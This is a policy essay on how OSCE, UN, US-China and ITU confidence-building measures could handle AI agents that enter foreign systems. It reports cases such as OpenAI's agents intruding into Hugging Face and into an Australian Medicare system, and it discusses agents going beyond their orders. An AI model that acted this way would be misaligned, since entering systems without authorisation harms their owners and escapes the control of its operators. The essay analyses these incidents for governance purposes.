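No state has yet used measure 3, on consultations, in a real case. States have tried it only in exercises, in 2024 and 2025. It is the measure rival states would need most if an AI agent from one broke into a system in the other.

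Under the OSCE's measure 9, Serbia led work on a glossary that now contains more than 2,000 national terms, but the states have given up trying to agree on common definitions. They would probably also struggle to agree on definitions of "agent" and "unauthorised access", since courts and regulators within single countries still disagree about them.

### AI at the UN's new forum

In 2026 the UN replaced a series of temporary working groups on cybersecurity with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Its first full session was in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarizes what states said there. UNIDIR staff prepared the summary with AI tools and then checked it.

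Several states, including France, Japan and Brazil, described AI as a force multiplier for attackers. It can automate the search for software flaws, speed up attacks, make phishing emails and faked videos more convincing, and help people with few resources carry out attacks. In all these cases, a person uses AI to attack someone. UNIDIR's passage on AI doesn't mention agents that enter a system without being told to. OpenAI announced on the second day of the session that its agents had intruded into Hugging Face, so delegations had hardly any time to prepare a position on it.

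Some states asked the forum not to repeat discussions about AI that other UN bodies are already having. This saves work, but agents' access to foreign systems could easily go undiscussed in both the forum and those bodies, because diplomats who deal with AI may see it as a cybersecurity problem and their cyber colleagues may see it as an AI problem. One of the forum's two working groups, led by Australia and Egypt, would be well suited to discuss it because the group deals with emerging threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure.

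### The US-China alert channel

The United States and China have come closer to an arrangement about AI itself. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

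President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel when they met at the White House later that week (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The agreement was apparently rather loose, since in early October Bessent still described the system as a proposal that Beijing would presumably accept (The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*). By 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. They also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

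The channel may cover AI agents. Bessent named them among the risks in October, and Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that alerts could cover an autonomous system's action if the other side might mistake it for an attack. An action by an American company's agent in a Chinese hospital would fit that description.

A week after Bessent's November speech, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has spoken of each side warning the other about incidents involving "its models". It is unclear how this would work if someone in Brazil downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank, since China might know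 nothing about the attack and couldn't stop it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of it. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This principle wouldn't cover a company's agent looking for health statistics, because that involves no military decision.

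The United States and China have some experience with such arrangements, having agreed in 2015 to respond promptly to each other's requests about cybercrime. They trust each other less now. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that earlier in September, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which Beijing denied. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, still considered the September talks a success because both sides had committed to further talks.

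### The ITU's work on identifiable agents

An alert is more useful if the sender knows whose agent was involved. On 9 July 2026 the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, announced a focus group on trustworthy AI agents at its AI for Good Summit in Geneva. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group will develop frameworks for agents that others can recognise, that stay within limits and remain answerable to the people they act for. The ITU worries about agents that impersonate people or take decisions that nobody authorised.

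A focus group gathers experts before the ITU begins work on a formal standard, and it can't oblige a state or a company to do anything. Its main benefit might be keeping national systems compatible. China already has identity codes for agents, and American companies are developing signatures for web requests. If neither side can read the other's identifiers, an honest agent operating abroad will be hard to tell from a dishonest one.

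### Four ways to extend existing measures

Puscas wrote in 2024 that many states were calling for confidence-building measures on AI but had not discussed at length what these should contain or who should take part. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California had held a workshop where companies, academics and officials suggested more concrete measures, including crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents and joint exercises. Three years after the workshop, OpenAI used a public inbox to report an intrusion by its own agent.

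States could apply existing cyber measures to agents in at least four ways. The first, a notice after an intrusion, resembles the workshop's incident sharing and one reported use of the US-China channel. None of the states or studies named here proposed the other three.

| Extension | Existing measures | What a state would disclose | Who could check it | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
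| Notice when an agent enters a foreign system | OSCE 3, 8 and 13, UN directory | The operator, the time, the system, and what the agent took or changed | The owner of the system, from its own logs | It admits fault and may expose its intelligence work |
| A contact point able to stop a company's agent | OSCE 8, UN directory | Which office has the power, and under what law | Other states, through drills | Foreign governments could misuse it |
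| Published national rules on agent access | OSCE 7, UN measure 3 | Who may refuse an agent, and how agents must identify themselves | Anyone who can read the rules | It wants to keep its security rules private |
| A pledge to keep state-run agents out of critical infrastructure | OSCE 15, UN measure 7 | Which sectors it will leave alone | Nobody reliably | It wants to keep options for spying and for war |

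States need a threshold for sending a notice, because agents visit enormous numbers of websites. A reasonable threshold would be that an agent got past an access control or obtained material that wasn't public. A hospital in Beijing, for example, could then compare the notice with its own records, which makes this measure easier to check than most cyber measures. But the hospital can check only the notices it receives, so a state could promptly report accidents involving its companies' agents without disclosing its own espionage.

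The notice also has to be sent securely. If it describes a flaw that the hospital hasn't repaired, anyone who intercepts it can exploit the flaw.

A contact who could stop an agent would need much more power than today's contacts have. Most are diplomats or members of technical teams, who can ask a company for help but not give it orders. Governments can act quickly when they have a suitable law. In June, one letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. But few states would want a foreign official to be able to trigger a shutdown with a phone call, because the caller might want to stop an agent that is collecting evidence of corruption from public records. The contact would therefore have to judge each request, which takes time, and could do nothing about a model downloaded to a private computer.

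States could test such a contact with a drill. The OSCE already runs exercises in which contacts have up to 48 hours to deal with a fictional incident. One of these could require each contact to find out which company runs a particular agent and have the agent stopped. That would at least show which contacts know whom to call.

Published rules would be the easiest of the four to adopt. UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, a public website, covers all 193 UN members and held more than 1,500 documents by the end of 2023. A state could use a short page there to explain whether agents must identify themselves, whose permission they need, and whom to contact after an accident. Companies would benefit too, because the rules differ widely. For example, Chinese rules and the EU's measures for Android take opposite approaches to an app developer who never replies. However, states might leave out their strictest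 rules. The notices against using OpenClaw in Chinese state offices became known only because people described them to reporters.

The pledge would be the hardest to negotiate, because it limits what a state does, not just what it tells others. Pleil calls limits on military activity the most difficult kind of CBM to negotiate. The OSCE and UN measures on critical infrastructure ask states to share information and protect it together, but they don't forbid anyone to enter it. A separate UN norm from 2015, also voluntary, asks states not to damage critical infrastructure intentionally. The pledge would go further by ruling out even entry that causes no damage.

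The argument for a pledge that singles out agents is that an agent may go beyond its orders and cause a crisis that no government chose. But a power company suffers just as much if a human hacker cuts the electricity. A state could keep the pledge by using human hackers instead, and the company would probably be unable to tell whether the state had kept its pledge.

### The Medicare case with these channels

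The Medicare intrusion shows how much the existing channels could have helped. Australia couldn't have used the OSCE's network because it is not one of the OSCE's 57 states, but the UN directory is open to both Australia and the United States. About 92 days passed between the agent's entry on 19 June and the day the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator.

| Delay | Length | Could the UN directory have shortened it? |
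|---|---|---|
| From the agent's entry to OpenAI's discovery | 54 days | No, because nobody knew there was anything to report |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email | 29 days | Only if OpenAI had told the US government |
| From the email to the first reader | Almost 36 hours | Perhaps not, because contacts have 48 hours to answer even a test |
| From the first reader to the national offices | About 8 days | Probably, by several days |

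The directory would have helped most with the last delay, saving perhaps a week out of three months. A message from an American official would have gone straight to a national office in Canberra, and Services Australia could have checked the report while others prepared a response.

Shortening the 29 days would save more time, but a confidence-building measure can't do that alone, because no public account suggests that the US government knew about the intrusion in August. Even if OpenAI had told the US government, the warning would have had to pass through two governments before it reached Services Australia.

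If Services Australia had noticed the intruder in June, Australia could have used the directory to ask the United States about it. The American contact would first have had to find out which company was responsible, and that might have led OpenAI to search its old test runs several weeks earlier than it did. This would have been a convenience between allies, but asking the same question between the United States and China might stop a government from retaliating against the wrong party.

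### Companies, secrecy and blame

The Medicare case also illustrates the most serious weakness of these measures, which is that they connect governments, while companies run most of the agents and keep the logs. The Straits Times' September report on the US-China talks mentions the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt the alert system. At the UN, states can object to the accreditation of outside organisations, and some did so before the July session. Critics said this kept out useful expertise, and others replied that it stopped the discussions from becoming political.

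Domestic reporting rules can help states warn each other about incidents involving AI agents. If Australia's planned reporting duty becomes law, its contact point will have information to share with other states when an Australian company's agent acts in unintended ways. The US-China channel would need a similar US duty to work well, but the White House prefers voluntary commitments. Without a duty, the channel would depend on companies choosing to report their own mistakes to the US government.

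Secrecy is a problem even where governments know what happened. Under the directory's principles, contacts keep their exchanges confidential unless both sides agree to share them. This encourages frank answers, but a third country might never learn that the same agent had been in its systems. Pleil observes that confidential arrangements can build trust between two states while making others suspicious. The United States and China could reduce this problem by telling other affected states the basic facts, such as the date and the operator, without revealing how the agent was detected.

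A dishonest state could also misuse these channels. If it were caught breaking into a rival's power grid, it might send a notice blaming a company's runaway agent. The events of 2026 make that excuse more believable. The rival could ask for the company's logs and for an outside investigation, such as the ones METR and Redwood Research carried out after the Hugging Face intrusion. A state that refused both would look guilty, and the excuse would work less well the second time. None of this would stop a state that had decided to attack, and Pleil accepts that CBMs can prevent only unintended conflicts.

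People can also blame the wrong party because someone has left false clues. In 2014 the attackers who broke into Sony Pictures first demanded a ransom, which made them look like ordinary criminals. The United States later blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. The "oai" labels in the RubyGems attack would have been even easier to fake. Consultations under OSCE measure 3 help here because a state can begin them on suspicion alone, before it has committed itself in public.

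The danger may be smaller than diplomats suggest. Pleil mentions in a footnote that no such deception has yet led to an escalation between states. Agents could change this because they can enter many systems quickly, but that is still a guess.

Some governments worry that voluntary confidence-building measures (CBMs) will replace binding rules. Puscas describes the same dispute in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons. Pakistan and others argued that CBMs should complement a treaty, not replace it, while Russia discussed their role in collective security without linking them to a treaty. Britain replied that CBMs don't rule out a treaty and that states would still need them to make one work. Britain's point seems right for AI agents too. A treaty could bar states from letting their companies' agents into foreign hospitals' systems, but after an accident one government would still have to call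 the other and explain what had happened.

Such a call also depends on the line staying open when relations are bad. The United States and Russia had direct lines for cyber incidents, including one between senior security officials, but these ended after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014. The OSCE's network, which includes both countries, kept running after the full-scale invasion of 2022, and Germany began to use it more because tensions had risen.
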